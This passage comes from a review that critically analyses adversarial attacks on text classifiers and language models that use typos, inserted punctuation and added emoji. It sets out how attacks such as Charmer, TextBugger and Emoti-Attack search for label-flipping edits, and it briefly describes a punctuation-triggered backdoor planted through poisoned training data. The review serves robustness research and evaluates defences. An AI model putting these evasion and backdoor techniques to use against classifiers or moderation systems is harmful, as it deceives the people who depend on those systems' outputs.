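In tests on film-review sentences, which averaged 214 places each, keeping more than 20 places raised the success rate only slightly. The alphabet of 96 is only an illustration. Charmer used the characters that occurred in each dataset, and their number ranged from 55 to 233.

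The search still needs many queries. One round on the 100-character text takes 201 + 1,940 = 2,141 queries, so four edits would take more than 8,500. A faster version that keeps only the most sensitive place needs 298 queries per round.

### Charmer and earlier attacks

Two older character-level attacks choose from far fewer edits. DeepWordBug (2018) ranks words by importance and puts random typos in the highest-ranked ones. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) instead generates five versions of each important word and picks the one that most lowers the correct label's score. For "foolish", these are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The last is a word substitution, so TextBugger is not purely a character-level attack.

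At the time, TextBugger succeeded on 100% of film reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services, compared with 68.1% and 56.3% for DeepWordBug. Against Amazon's service, it altered only 1.2% of the words. The companies told Li and colleagues they would fix the problem.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues later ran these attacks and several word-substitution attacks on the same BERT classifiers. The table shows the results for AG News and for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

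| Attack | Success rate, AG News | Mean edit distance, AG News | Success rate, SST-2 | Mean edit distance, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 100% | 1.47 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 81.39% | 3.74 |
| TextBugger | 50.85% | 19.79 | 68.49% | 5.97 |
| TextFooler | 78.98% | 53.18 | 95.16% | 17.17 |
| BERT-Attack | 29.90% | 20.66 | 69.57% | 12.19 |

Edit distance is an unfair measure for TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which don't try to keep it small. DeepWordBug is a more informative comparison, and Charmer succeeded more often than DeepWordBug with about a third of the edits. Charmer also worked on Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Its faster version succeeded on 95.47% of the SST-2 sentences with an average of 2.55 edits.

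Many of Charmer's edits do not look like typing errors. The most common edits insert punctuation marks and other symbols, as in "for$ce" for "force". Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the small edit distances and similarity scores to infer that the edited texts keep their meaning, but similarity scores are unreliable for misspelled words. Neither measure shows whether readers would find "for$ce" suspicious.

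They rejected another automatic measure, perplexity, which indicates how unlikely a text is under a language model. With GPT-2, "This film is good" had a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. A limit on perplexity would therefore allow the word change that reverses the opinion and reject the harmless typo.

### What TextBugger's readers noticed

Li and colleagues recruited 297 crowd workers to label 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. The texts came from film reviews and a collection of online comments. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts, which is good evidence of validity. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) reported a similar result from a smaller check in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, where 48 of 50 misspelled reviews kept their sentiment,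 compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

The evidence on naturalness is weaker. Li and colleagues also asked the workers to mark suspicious words and inappropriate expressions. The workers found 30.1% of TextBugger's changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Split words were the easiest changes to find and substituted words the hardest. Li and colleagues concluded that the changes were inconspicuous.

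But a reader who misses most of the changes can still notice that something is wrong. In the attack on the study's simplest classifier, TextBugger altered about ten words per film review. If a reader had an independent 30.1% chance of finding each change, they would find at least one change in 97% of such reviews. The study did not test whether readers would then suspect an attack. The original texts already contained plenty of errors, so a reader could easily take an added typo for the writer's mistake.

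### Correcting the spelling first

According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, character-level attacks had lost relevance because defences against misspellings seemed strong. The objection to these attacks is that if people can see a misspelling and work out the intended word, a program can correct it too.

Li and colleagues tested Microsoft's spell checker as a defence against TextBugger. On film reviews, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and from 70.1% to 22.2% against Google's. Against Google's Perspective, the rate fell only from 60.1% to 35.6%. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the substituted words, so some of the remaining successes probably came from correctly spelled words.

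Pruthi and colleagues built a spelling corrector to defend against attacks. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. A network then predicts the intended word using the rest of the sentence. Swapping two inner letters leaves the representation unchanged, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" are the same input. One version of the corrector replaces any word the network doesn't recognize with the neutral word "a".

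A single well-chosen edit reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%. When the neutral-word corrector processed the text first, accuracy under attack was 75.0%, but accuracy on unaltered text fell by two percentage points. Swaps alone did not reduce the corrected system's accuracy.

The most accurate corrector, which consulted a second, larger network, made errors on 6.9% of words, compared with 10.6% for the neutral-word version. However, it protected BERT less well, leaving it with 73.0% accuracy under attack. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different outputs an attacker can produce. If the neutral-word version changes ten misspellings of an unfamiliar word to "a", the attacker has one result to work with instead of ten.

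*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that share a possible misspelling and gives each group a single code. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both be misspelled as "aut". The classifier receives only the codes, so it cannot distinguish words in the same group. Grouping more words therefore makes it more stable but loses information. The paper's better method balances stability against information, and keeps some frequent words in separate groups even though this makes a few rare words less stable.

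Because each sentence and all its allowed misspellings produce only a small set of code sequences, Jones and colleagues could check them all instead of relying on a search. Across six tasks, with one typo allowed in each word, their system classified 71.3% of texts correctly under every possible combination of typos. Under the same conditions, the corrector by Pruthi and colleagues was only 35.3% accurate against a simple greedy attack.

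### Five rules for the attacker

Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that these two defences work only if the attacker obeys strict rules. They identified five rules and ran Charmer on SST-2 under all five, then removed one at a time. The table shows the attack's success rates and, for each rule, a common kind of mistake that breaks it.

| Rule removed | A slip that breaks it | Success against the corrector | Success against robust encodings |
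|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Change only lowercase English letters | "alot" for "a lot" | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| Keep the first character | "ebcause" for "because" | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Keep the last character | "becaus" for "because" | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Leave words of under four characters alone | "tje" for "the" | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Change each word at most once | "seperatly" for "separately" | 74.09% | 5.46% |

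With all five rules removed, Charmer succeeded on every text against both defences. Against BERT without a defence, it succeeded on 96.65% of texts even with all the rules in place. The rules therefore do little to protect the classifier on their own, but they matter because the defender can use them to anticipate an attacker's changes.

Only some typical typos fit the rules. A single wrong letter in the middle of a long word does, but people also leave out spaces, drop final letters and mistype short words. Pruthi and colleagues based their restrictions on reading research, which found that people can understand words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. This gives reason to expect altered text to remain readable, but it doesn't show where typing errors occur. Spammers also have no reason to follow the rules, as long as the recipient can read the message.

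Removing the lowercase rule also lets Charmer insert spaces, punctuation and unusual letters, as in "æharming" for "charming", so the jump from 0.96% to 98.09% does not show that ordinary typos defeat robust encodings. Both defences struggled especially with split words. The corrector turned "ch rming" into "cold running", and the robust encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing".

This looks like a weakness of these two defences rather than of spelling correction in general. Both produce one output for each string between spaces, so they cannot rejoin the halves of a split word. When Li and colleagues tested Microsoft's checker on film reviews, it corrected split words more often than any other type of change. A corrector that can also join words might withstand Charmer much better.

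The tests with Microsoft's checker were also easier because Li and colleagues appear to have generated texts that fooled the unprotected services and corrected them afterwards. Charmer attacked the classifier and the corrector together, so it could search for misspellings that the corrector would get wrong. In one example, it changed "astounding" to "antounding", which breaks none of the five rules, and the corrector changed this to "annoying", turning praise into a complaint. A defender who wants to show that misspellings are easy to reverse has to test against an attacker who can query the whole system.

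The main alternative is to train the classifier on misspelled texts. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes this approach alongside methods that build small harmful changes into the training objective. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer's single edits, the success rate of a one-edit attack on SST-2 fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%. The training gave no protection against TextFooler, which still succeeded on 95.2% of texts. Pruthi and colleagues had found much less benefit from similar training, which raised accuracy under one-edit attacks only from 45.8% to 47.0%. They observed that their models failed to generalize to attacks on words not seen in training.

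### When a misspelling is another word

An attack limited to character edits can still turn one word into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the output of several attacks on the sentence "Everyone really likes the newest benefits". The attack by Pruthi and colleagues changed "likes" to "lies", and Charmer changed it to "Yikes". In another sentence, DeepWordBug turned "for the most part" into "for the most art".

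Each of these edits replaces one English word with another, so none is a zero-word perturbation, even in the broad sense. "Lkes" and "lies" are both one edit from "likes", but a reader can correct only "lkes" without thinking.

Some of these edits also change the correct label, as when "now funny" becomes "not funny". A classifier can be 1-robust at either phrase only if it mislabels one of them. The rule against changing words of under four characters helps because it stops the attacker from changing "not". It also hinders the attacker little, since removing it hardly raised Charmer's success rate against either defence.

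*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on CLIP in which small edits changed a prompt's meaning. CLIP represents captions and images as vectors in a shared space, and image generators use its text encoder to interpret prompts. An attack allowed to change any two characters of a prompt turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". The generator correctly drew what the altered prompt described, so the image no longer matched the original caption.

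They therefore forbade edits that create new English words. Their program looks up the words in a dictionary and accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of English words in the text. Changing "bear" to "beer" leaves the number unchanged, so the program rejects it. The program could still change "grass" to "grads", because "grads" was not in the dictionary.

The rule also helped preserve CLIP's accuracy at classifying images when they trained the encoder to resist misspellings. Accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.6% with the rule and to 65.5% without it, probably because unrestricted training teaches the encoder to treat words such as "bear" and "beer" as the same, which makes it worse at matching words to pictures. However, the rule slightly reduced protection against misspellings. On AG News, accuracy under a one-edit attack rose from 44.5% before training to 63.2% with the rule and 66.3%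 without it.

The researchers did not apply the rule to the attack in that news test, so the attack could still turn one English word into another. Some of the errors it caused may be reasonable labels for texts whose meaning had changed.

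## Attacks that change only punctuation

Charmer could insert any character, but its most common edits were punctuation marks and other symbols. Two papers from 2023 present attacks that use only such marks. *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (Formento, Foo and colleagues, 2023) puts marks inside words, as in "withou't". *Punctuation-level Attack* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) changes a single mark in the whole text. Both attacks keep every word's letters in order, so they are zero-word perturbations in the strict sense, and both papers argue that this is easier on the reader than misspelling or replacing words. Formento and colleagues timed two people reading altered words aloud, while Wang and colleagues did not test any readers.

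### Marks inside words

The main attack by Formento and colleagues is a variant of DeepWordBug with score-only access:

1. It ranks the words by importance, as TextFooler does.
2. It takes the highest-ranked word, skipping stop words and single letters, and generates versions with one mark (an apostrophe, say) at each position inside the word.
3. It queries the classifier with each version and keeps the most damaging one, provided that the sentence similarity stays above 0.8.
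4. If the label has not changed, it moves on to the next word.

In one MR review, changing "the movie is without intent" to "the movie is withou't intent" flipped BERT's prediction from "negative" to "positive". BERT's tokenizer splits text at punctuation, so the apostrophe breaks "without" into pieces.

The table shows accuracy before and after the apostrophe attack. In the "random position" version, the program tries only one randomly chosen position in each word. MNLI is an entailment dataset like SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI it decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing.

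| Dataset and classifier | Before | Apostrophe, every position | Apostrophe, random position | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BERT | 83.8% | 19.6% | 39.0% | 43.2% |
| MR, RoBERTa | 88.0% | 18.8% | 43.6% | 50.0% |
| MNLI, BERT | 82.8% | 12.2% | 26.0% | 15.6% |
| SNLI, BERT | 91.2% | 10.2% | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| QNLI, BERT | 91.2% | 27.6% | 39.6% | 30.8% |
| QQP, BERT | 90.4% | 47.0% | 52.4% | 46.8% |

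For BERT on MR, the fall in accuracy to 19.6% means an attack success rate of 77%. Much of the apostrophe attack's lead over DeepWordBug comes from its search, although Formento and colleagues conclude that punctuation is more effective than letters. DeepWordBug tries four random edits per word, while the apostrophe attack tries every position. When the apostrophe is placed at random, the attack does worse than DeepWordBug on four of the six rows, though it then has only one candidate per word. In a fairer comparison, the researchers inserted either a mark or a letter with the same number of queries. The apostrophe kept a small advantage on MR, lowering BERT's accuracy by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points more than the letters did.

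Grammar checking stops many of these insertions, although the paper's abstract claims it does not. When LanguageTool screened the altered reviews, BERT's accuracy under the apostrophe attack rose from 19.6% to 65.6%, cutting the attack's success rate from 77% to about 22%. With commas inside words, accuracy rose to 80.0%, close to the unattacked figure. The checker helped less on MNLI, where the apostrophe attack still succeeded on about half of the texts.

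### What reading speed measures

To judge the effect on readers, Formento and colleagues adapted the Test of Word Reading Efficiency (TOWRE), which clinicians use to help diagnose dyslexia and other reading difficulties in children. The test-taker reads a list of words aloud as quickly and accurately as possible while the tester records time, errors and self-corrections. In their version, each list had 36 words of four to nine letters and a one-minute limit. Two people took the test, one from Singapore and one from Brazil.

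| Words | Words per minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87 | 0% |
| Apostrophes inserted | 63 | 1.4% |
| Mixed punctuation inserted | 32.5 | 6.2% |
| Letters inserted | 7 | 71.4% |

The altered words came from a cruder attack that needs no scores and inserts marks at random, not from the search attack, which puts one mark in a word. The random attack was set to 80%, which turns "financially" into something like "f'i'n'a'n'c'i'a'l'l'y".

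As a test of legibility, this is believable even with two readers, because the differences are so large. An apostrophe is obviously not part of the word's spelling, so readers can ignore it, whereas an extra letter might belong there. But a legible change can still be noticeable. Anyone who reads "f'i'n'a'n'c'i'a'l'l'y" aloud correctly has seen the apostrophes and would surely say so if asked, though nobody asked these readers. The time measures how hard it is to recover the word, and a reader can recover it quickly while thinking that the text looks very strange.

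A fast reader may have missed an inserted apostrophe, or noticed it and carried on. *Follow the eyes*, a study of gaze and grammaticality, distinguishes seeing from noticing and points out that people often rush past a misspelling because they have already predicted the word. The reading speeds don't suggest that the apostrophes were invisible either, since they slowed readers by 27%. Elsewhere in their paper, Formento and colleagues themselves call the insertions "very noticeable to a human".

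Their evidence on validity is better. Two students who were native English speakers judged 100 MR reviews from the search attack. They labelled 98% of them correctly and rated every altered review as similar to its original. The paper reports their grammar ratings as 3.14 out of 5 for the originals and 4.43 for the altered reviews. These two figures are probably swapped, since stray apostrophes should not improve grammar. The raters' agreement on the grammar of the altered reviews was also no better than chance.

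The automatic similarity score is even less useful. It was exactly 1 for inserted apostrophes and hyphens in every test, most likely because the sentence encoder discards those marks before the comparison. If so, the minimum of 0.8 could not have rejected any such insertion.

### Changing one mark in the whole text

Wang and colleagues let the attacker use one of four operations, once, without changing the inside of any word. They illustrate the operations with a sentence from CoLA, a dataset of sentences to be classified as acceptable or unacceptable English. The sentence says that most people "consider, even though the courts didn't actually find, Klaus guilty of murder". The classifier rated the unaltered sentence acceptable with a score of 99.7%.

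- **Insertion** adds a comma near the end. The classifier now rates the sentence unacceptable, with a score of 96.6%.
- **Displacement** moves the comma after "consider" to the place before it (93.0% unacceptable).
- **Deletion** removes that comma (84.4%).
- **Replacement** swaps the comma after "find" for a full-width comma, the kind used in Chinese text (98.8%).

The last of these is more like substituting a look-alike character than changing punctuation, and the Unicode normalisation that converts full-width letters would undo it.

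The number of possible changes depends on the operation. For a text with n tokens and t punctuation marks, and k marks to choose from, there are about kn insertions, nt displacements, kt replacements and t deletions. Trying all of them takes one query each. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues train a program to guess the best change in advance, for an attacker who sees only labels:

1. The attacker sends a collection of texts to the victim and records the labels. A substitute model, built on BERT, learns to reproduce them.
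2. For a new text, the substitute computes one vector for the text. It also computes a vector for each punctuation mark, which the attacker can store and reuse.
3. Each position gets a vector of sines and cosines from a fixed formula, so no model has to run.
4. The program builds a vector for every possible change out of these parts. For an insertion, it can simply add them: E = E(text) + E(position) + E(mark).
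5. A second classifier, trained on earlier changes labelled as successes or failures, compares each candidate vector with the vector of the original text. The attacker submits the candidate with the highest predicted chance of success.

Because of step 4, the language model processes one sentence instead of hundreds of nearly identical ones. Wang and colleagues call the result a zero-query attack. The search on a new text makes no queries, but the attacker used queries earlier to train the substitute.

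### Why insertion does best

In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the success rate when the attacker tries every possible change of that type, and the figure in brackets is the rate when the attacker submits only the program's first choice. WANLI is another entailment dataset, and all six classifiers use language models from the same general family as BERT.

| Dataset and classifier | Insertion | Displacement | Replacement | Deletion |
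|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, ELECTRA | 90.8% (67.4%) | 80.4% (36.1%) | 74.6% (24.6%) | 5.9% (5.2%) |
| CoLA, XLM-R | 93.7% (28.8%) | 80.7% (43.1%) | 20.2% (6.6%) | 5.9% (4.9%) |
| QQP, DistilBERT 1 | 47.2% (14.7%) | 26.8% (8.5%) | 19.7% (7.6%) | 6.0% (3.9%) |
| QQP, DistilBERT 2 | 48.2% (8.7%) | 23.4% (7.2%) | 29.7% (16.7%) | 7.0% (5.1%) |
| WANLI, RoBERTa | 66.7% (8.4%) | 26.1% (5.1%) | 45.8% (8.5%) | 6.2% (3.2%) |
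| WANLI, DeBERTa | 80.1% (15.3%) | 38.4% (10.3%) | 54.8% (6.9%) | 9.0% (5.7%) |

When the attacker tries every possible edit, insertion succeeds most often in every row and deletion least often, mainly because they allow different numbers of attempts. An average WANLI text allows 1,161 insertions but only about three deletions. "The doctor is a joy to watch." has one mark to delete, so the attack fails if deleting it doesn't change the label. The published averages imply that the attacker chooses from about 36 marks, so the same sentence allows about 36 replacements and nearly 300 insertions.

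Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that an inserted mark disturbs more of the input than a changed word does, because it shifts every later token by one position. This can't explain the ranking, since replacement beats deletion in every row even though a deletion shifts the later tokens and a replacement shifts none. The number of attempts doesn't fully explain the ranking either, since on CoLA about 12 displacements per sentence did more damage to XLM-R than 41 replacements.

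When the program gets only one attempt, insertion loses its lead in three of the six rows, because the program has to pick the right change from many more candidates. Wang and colleagues describe the 90.8% and 93.7% on CoLA as single-shot results, but their table gives those figures for the exhaustive search and lists single-shot rates of 67.4% and 28.8%. On WANLI, the first choice fooled RoBERTa on 8.4% of the texts. TextFooler, limited to changing one word, reached 20.6% with about 24 queries per text.

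### Do readers overlook punctuation?

Wang and colleagues argue that readers won't notice the changes because punctuation marks are thinner and smaller than words, and changing one alters no word. They also report high similarity scores, but these come from a model rather than from readers.

The closest evidence on whether people notice such changes comes from *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023). Here the attacker instead has access to the training data and plants altered texts in it, so that the classifier learns to give a chosen label whenever certain punctuation marks appear. The researchers mixed 40 altered news items with 160 unaltered ones and asked annotators which were machine-generated. The annotators were right 78.3% of the time when the attack had replaced two punctuation marks, in places that a language model scored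 as natural for the new marks, and 90.3% of the time when it had inserted a rare word.

Answering "human" every time would have scored 80%, so those accuracies alone don't show how well annotators spotted the changes. Sheng and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. Together, the two scores imply that annotators flagged roughly 32% of the items with altered punctuation and 10% of the unaltered ones, compared with about 75% and 6% for the inserted rare word. Changed punctuation is therefore much harder to spot than a stray word, but readers do spot some of it. The attack by Wang and colleagues changes one mark instead of two, which should make it harder to notice, but it uses the position most likely to fool the classifier, even if no writer would put a comma there.

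### When a comma changes the correct label

Adding a punctuation mark can change a sentence's meaning, even though a reader who overlooks the mark can't be misled by it. In an entailment task, the premise "No patients complained." contradicts the hypothesis "Some patients complained." Inserting one comma changes the premise to "No, patients complained.", which entails the hypothesis, so the correct label changes from "contradiction" to "entailment". A classifier that changes its answer accordingly is correct, but the attack would count the change as a success.

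A question mark can do something similar. "The doctor is a joy to watch." entails "Watching the doctor is a pleasure." If the premise ends in a question mark instead, it no longer asserts anything, and "neutral" is at least a reasonable label. This matters because, on average, the question mark fooled the classifiers most often.

Marks inserted inside words are less likely to change a sentence's meaning, but they still can. The hyphen attack could turn "the doctor resigned" into "the doctor re-signed", which keeps every letter in place but means nearly the opposite.

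The problem is worst for CoLA, where the label records whether the sentence is acceptable. The deletion in the example leaves only one of the two commas that belong around "even though the courts didn't actually find", and a careful reader might well call the result unacceptable. *Punctuation and Implicit Prosody in Silent Reading* (Drury, Baum and colleagues, 2016) tested single-comma changes on 26 English speakers. The readers accepted "While the boy was browsing the book, the game slipped off the table" much less often with an extra comma after "browsing". They also accepted "While the boy was browsing, the book slipped off the table" less often without its comma. Recordings of their brain activity showed a response to commas like the one listeners have to phrase boundaries in speech.

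Drury and colleagues showed the sentences one word at a time and asked for a judgment after each word, so their readers paid closer attention than most people do. Ordinary readers may be more forgiving. Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein argue in *Nightmare at test time* that people rely less on punctuation than parsers (programs that analyze a sentence's grammatical structure), and that writers often omit it in informal text. Someone who takes the comma in "No, patients complained" for a mistake will keep the original label. A linguist might also say that commas are a matter of spelling and don't affect whether a sentence is grammatical.

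Still, it is suspicious that the success rates are highest on CoLA, whose sentences are short and offer the fewest places to insert a mark. A stray comma can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, in which case the classifier is right to change its label. Some of the successes must be real errors, because a comma rarely makes an unacceptable sentence acceptable, and a switch in that direction is hard to defend. Wang and colleagues don't report the two directions separately and didn't have anyone relabel the altered texts, so their rates are upper limits on how often one mark causes a real error.

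Researchers still use punctuation swaps as a test. *DAMASHA* (2025), which covers the detection of AI-written passages in texts of mixed authorship, includes them because tokenizers use punctuation as a cue to structure. The obvious defence is to remove all punctuation before classification, which makes the original text and all four of Wang and colleagues' variants identical. When Formento and colleagues retrained BERT on film reviews without punctuation, accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 84.7%. Accuracy would probably fall further in an entailment task, since the classifier could no longer distinguish "No patients complained" from "No, patients complained".

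## Emoji added around an unchanged text

Like punctuation marks, emoji can be added to a text without changing its words. In *Emoti-Attack*, Zhang (2025) put sequences of emoji before and after a text and reported success rates of 40% to 96%. Zhang accurately calls this a "zero-word-perturbation" attack, but emoji have meanings, so adding them can change the correct label. This is a particular risk in Zhang's two tasks, because one is about emotions and the other probably asks which emoji belongs to a tweet.

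### How the attack works

The attacker adds a sequence s before the text x and another, s′, after it, which gives s ⊕ x ⊕ s′. The sequences can include standard emoji and also emoticons typed with ordinary characters, such as ":)", ";-P" and "QaQ". Each must have between l_min and l_max symbols, and both must match the sentiment of the text according to a separate sentiment model, f_sen:

f_sen(s) = f_sen(s′) = f_sen(x)

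"The doctor is a joy to watch." could therefore get smiling faces but not crying ones. Within these limits, the attacker tries to maximise

L = log p(ŷ | s ⊕ x ⊕ s′) − log p(y | s ⊕ x ⊕ s′)

Here p is the classifier's probability for a label, y is the original label and ŷ is the most probable wrong label. L is positive when ŷ is more probable than y. For example, if adding emoji to a comment originally labelled "annoyance" results in probabilities of 0.30 for "annoyance" and 0.45 for "anger", L is about 0.41 and the attack has succeeded.

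A neural network, the generator, reads the text and writes the emoji one at a time. Zhang trains it in two phases:

1. The generator learns from examples that pair texts with emoji sequences. At each position, training raises the probability of the example's next emoji, given the text, the earlier emoji and the required length.
2. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces its own sequences, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward combines the effect on the classifier with the variety of the sequences, and Zhang averages it over several steps to keep training stable.

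The generator trains on examples before reinforcement learning because, without them, it starts with no information about what emoji mean and tends to settle on poor sequences.

### Success rates

Zhang attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two datasets, GoEmotions and "Tweet Emoji". The table shows the success rates when the generator could produce 1, 3, 15 or 30 candidates per text, and the average number of queries with 30 candidates.

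| Dataset and classifier | 1 candidate | 3 | 15 | 30 | Queries with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, RoBERTa | 79.51% | 90.25% | 95.17% | 96.09% | 3.77 |
| GoEmotions, BERT | 73.13% | 77.87% | 82.64% | 87.52% | 8.10 |
| Tweet Emoji, RoBERTa | 71.54% | 86.78% | 92.56% | 95.00% | 3.85 |
| Tweet Emoji, BERT | 40.46% | 59.16% | 84.74% | 90.58% | 6.62 |

The attacker apparently submits the candidates one after another until the label changes. In the last row, this would take an average of 2.0 to 2.2 queries with three candidates, and Zhang reports 2.08. These counts exclude the queries made during training, when the reward depends on the classifier's output. Zhang didn't run any earlier attack on the same datasets, so the claim that Emoti-Attack needs far fewer queries than other methods is based on figures from other experiments.

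RoBERTa was more vulnerable than BERT in every comparison. Zhang suggests this may be due to differences in how the models were trained and how they encode context, but the tokenizers could also explain it. RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any emoji as a series of bytes, while BERT's may replace many emoji with the same "unknown" token, leaving a classifier unable to tell them apart.

Zhang also tested five larger language models from 2024.

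| Model | GoEmotions, 15 candidates | GoEmotions, 30 | Tweet Emoji, 15 | Tweet Emoji, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.00% | 92.66% | 92.32% | 95.34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.37% | 85.68% | 87.10% | 90.12% |
| GPT-4o | 75.00% | 79.00% | 81.00% | 86.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.85% | 82.32% | 77.49% | 81.99% |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 77.81% | 83.28% | 86.82% | 90.35% |

Zhang calls GPT-4o the most robust of the five models, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lower rates on Tweet Emoji. All four GPT-4o figures are whole percentages, which suggests that it was tested on only about 100 texts. With that sample size, a rate of 79% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the two models may not differ.

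There seems to be no published test of Emoti-Attack on later models. In the nearest newer work, *EmoRAG* (2025) tests emoticons against systems that retrieve documents before answering a question, and *False Friends in the Shell* (2026) examines language models that misunderstand emoticons. Neither shows whether adding matching emoji would still change a current model's label.

### How often was the first label right?

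Zhang's success rates may include texts that the classifier already got wrong. An attack counts as successful whenever the classifier labels the altered text differently from the unaltered one, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered texts or mention excluding the misclassified ones.

This matters because emotion classification and emoji prediction are both hard. In *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier trained on the paper's dataset got an average F1 score of only 0.46. In a 2018 emoji prediction competition, described below, the most accurate program was right on 47% of the English tweets. In *Emojis Decoded* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chose the right emoji for 22% of 5,000 tweets from the competition.

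If GPT-4o does about as well as GPT-4 and Zhang kept the misclassified tweets, most of the reported successes on Tweet Emoji replaced one wrong label with another, and a few may have replaced a wrong label with the right one. An unsure classifier's prediction is also easy to change. With 20 or more labels, the top one may score only slightly above the next, and almost any addition could change which label ranks first.

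### What the 0% perturbation rate counts

Zhang reports a perturbation rate of 0% for Emoti-Attack in every test on BERT and RoBERTa and treats this as the attack's main advantage. In research on word substitution, the perturbation rate is the share of words that an attack changes. Emoti-Attack never changes a word, and Zhang's count ignores additions, so the rate is 0% by definition, no matter what or how much the attacker adds.

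The same rule would give 0% to an attack that added "Just kidding!" after a film review. Edit distance does count additions, so placing five emoji around the 29-character text "The doctor is a joy to watch." counts as at least five insertions. Charmer needed fewer than five edits on average to change the label of a whole news item.

### The stealth score

Zhang also defines a score for how inconspicuous the added emoji are:

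η(x, s, s′) = α · δ(x, s, s′) + (1 − α) · γ(|s| + |s′|)

The term δ is 1 if both sequences match the sentiment of the text and 0 otherwise. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sentiment relative to length. The term γ falls as the combined length l of the two sequences grows:

γ(l) = max(0, 1 − (l − l_min) / (l_max − l_min))

The paper gives no values for α, l_min or l_max, so this example uses 0.6, 1 and 10. If an attacker puts two smiling faces before "The doctor is a joy to watch." and three after it, the combined length is 5, so γ = 1 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56. The sentiment matches, so δ = 1 and the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.56 ≈ 0.82. If the sentiment model rated one of the sequences negative, the score would drop to 0.22.

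The formula ignores where the text appears. Five smiling faces around a birthday message get the same score as five around a court judgment, although they would surprise readers only in the judgment. Zhang doesn't report the scores of the sequences that fooled the classifiers. The training objective rewards matching sentiment but has no length penalty, so it doesn't favour short sequences.

### Two guarantees that fail

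Zhang claims that for any text there is always an emoji sequence that matches its sentiment and changes the classifier's label, because there are so many sequences to choose from. With 1,000 symbols, there are a billion sequences of length three. But a large number of sequences doesn't guarantee that any of them will change the label. A classifier that deletes all emoji and emoticons before processing the text will give the same label with or without them.

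Such a classifier is easy to build, at least for standard emoji. Emoticons take more work, because a filter for emoji characters leaves ":)" in place and removing punctuation as well still leaves "QaQ". Removing emoji can also lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label the sentiment of 805 tweets with and without their emoji. Without them, accuracy fell from 71.67% to 70.19% for GPT-3.5 and from 70.31% to 69.56% for GPT-4. The drop was larger when GPT-4 had to recognise irony in 405 tweets, from 81.2% to 77.0%.

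The other guarantee is that a successful attack can have a stealth score as close to 1 as anyone likes. For any small positive number ε, Zhang states that there are sequences that change the label and have η ≥ 1 − ε. The definition of γ rules this out. Each sequence must contain at least l_min symbols, so their combined length is at least 2 · l_min, and therefore

γ ≤ 1 − l_min / (l_max − l_min)

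whenever the right-hand side is not negative. With the values in the example, γ can't exceed 8/9, and the best possible score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 8/9 ≈ 0.96. No attack can reach 0.99. The same holds for any minimum length of 1 or more, as long as length has some weight in the score.

Setting the minimum length to 0 doesn't help, because a score of 1 would then require two empty sequences, which leave the text and its label unchanged. Zhang could repair the formula by measuring the combined length against 2 · l_min and 2 · l_max. The shortest matching sequences would then score 1, but they might still fail to fool the classifier.

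### What readers would notice

Zhang argues that emoji are less noticeable than changed characters or words, but the paper reports no reader study. *The lexicalization of emojis* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 98 Chinese speakers reading sentences. When an emoji followed the word it illustrated, readers looked at it for about 0.3 seconds on average, slightly less than at the word. These averages exclude cases where a reader skipped the emoji, so they don't show how often that happened.

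Emoti-Attack puts emoji at both the beginning and the end of the text, where their position may also attract attention. Upadhyay, Gunraj and Phillips (2023), in *Mad or mad-mad*, describe an earlier experiment in which readers looked more often at emoji at the beginning of a sentence and longer at emoji at the end. They add that people rarely start a text message with an emoji.

However, a reader who sees an emoji may not suspect an attack. *Emoji-Based Transfer Learning for Sentiment Tasks* (2021) describes a collection of 323 million English tweets, 17% of which contained emoji. A smiling face at the end of a tweet is ordinary, so Emoti-Attack could well look more natural than an apostrophe inside a word. Only readers can judge whether a sequence of emoji at each end of the text still looks ordinary, and nobody has asked them, although researchers did ask readers about word substitution.

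### Does the correct label survive?

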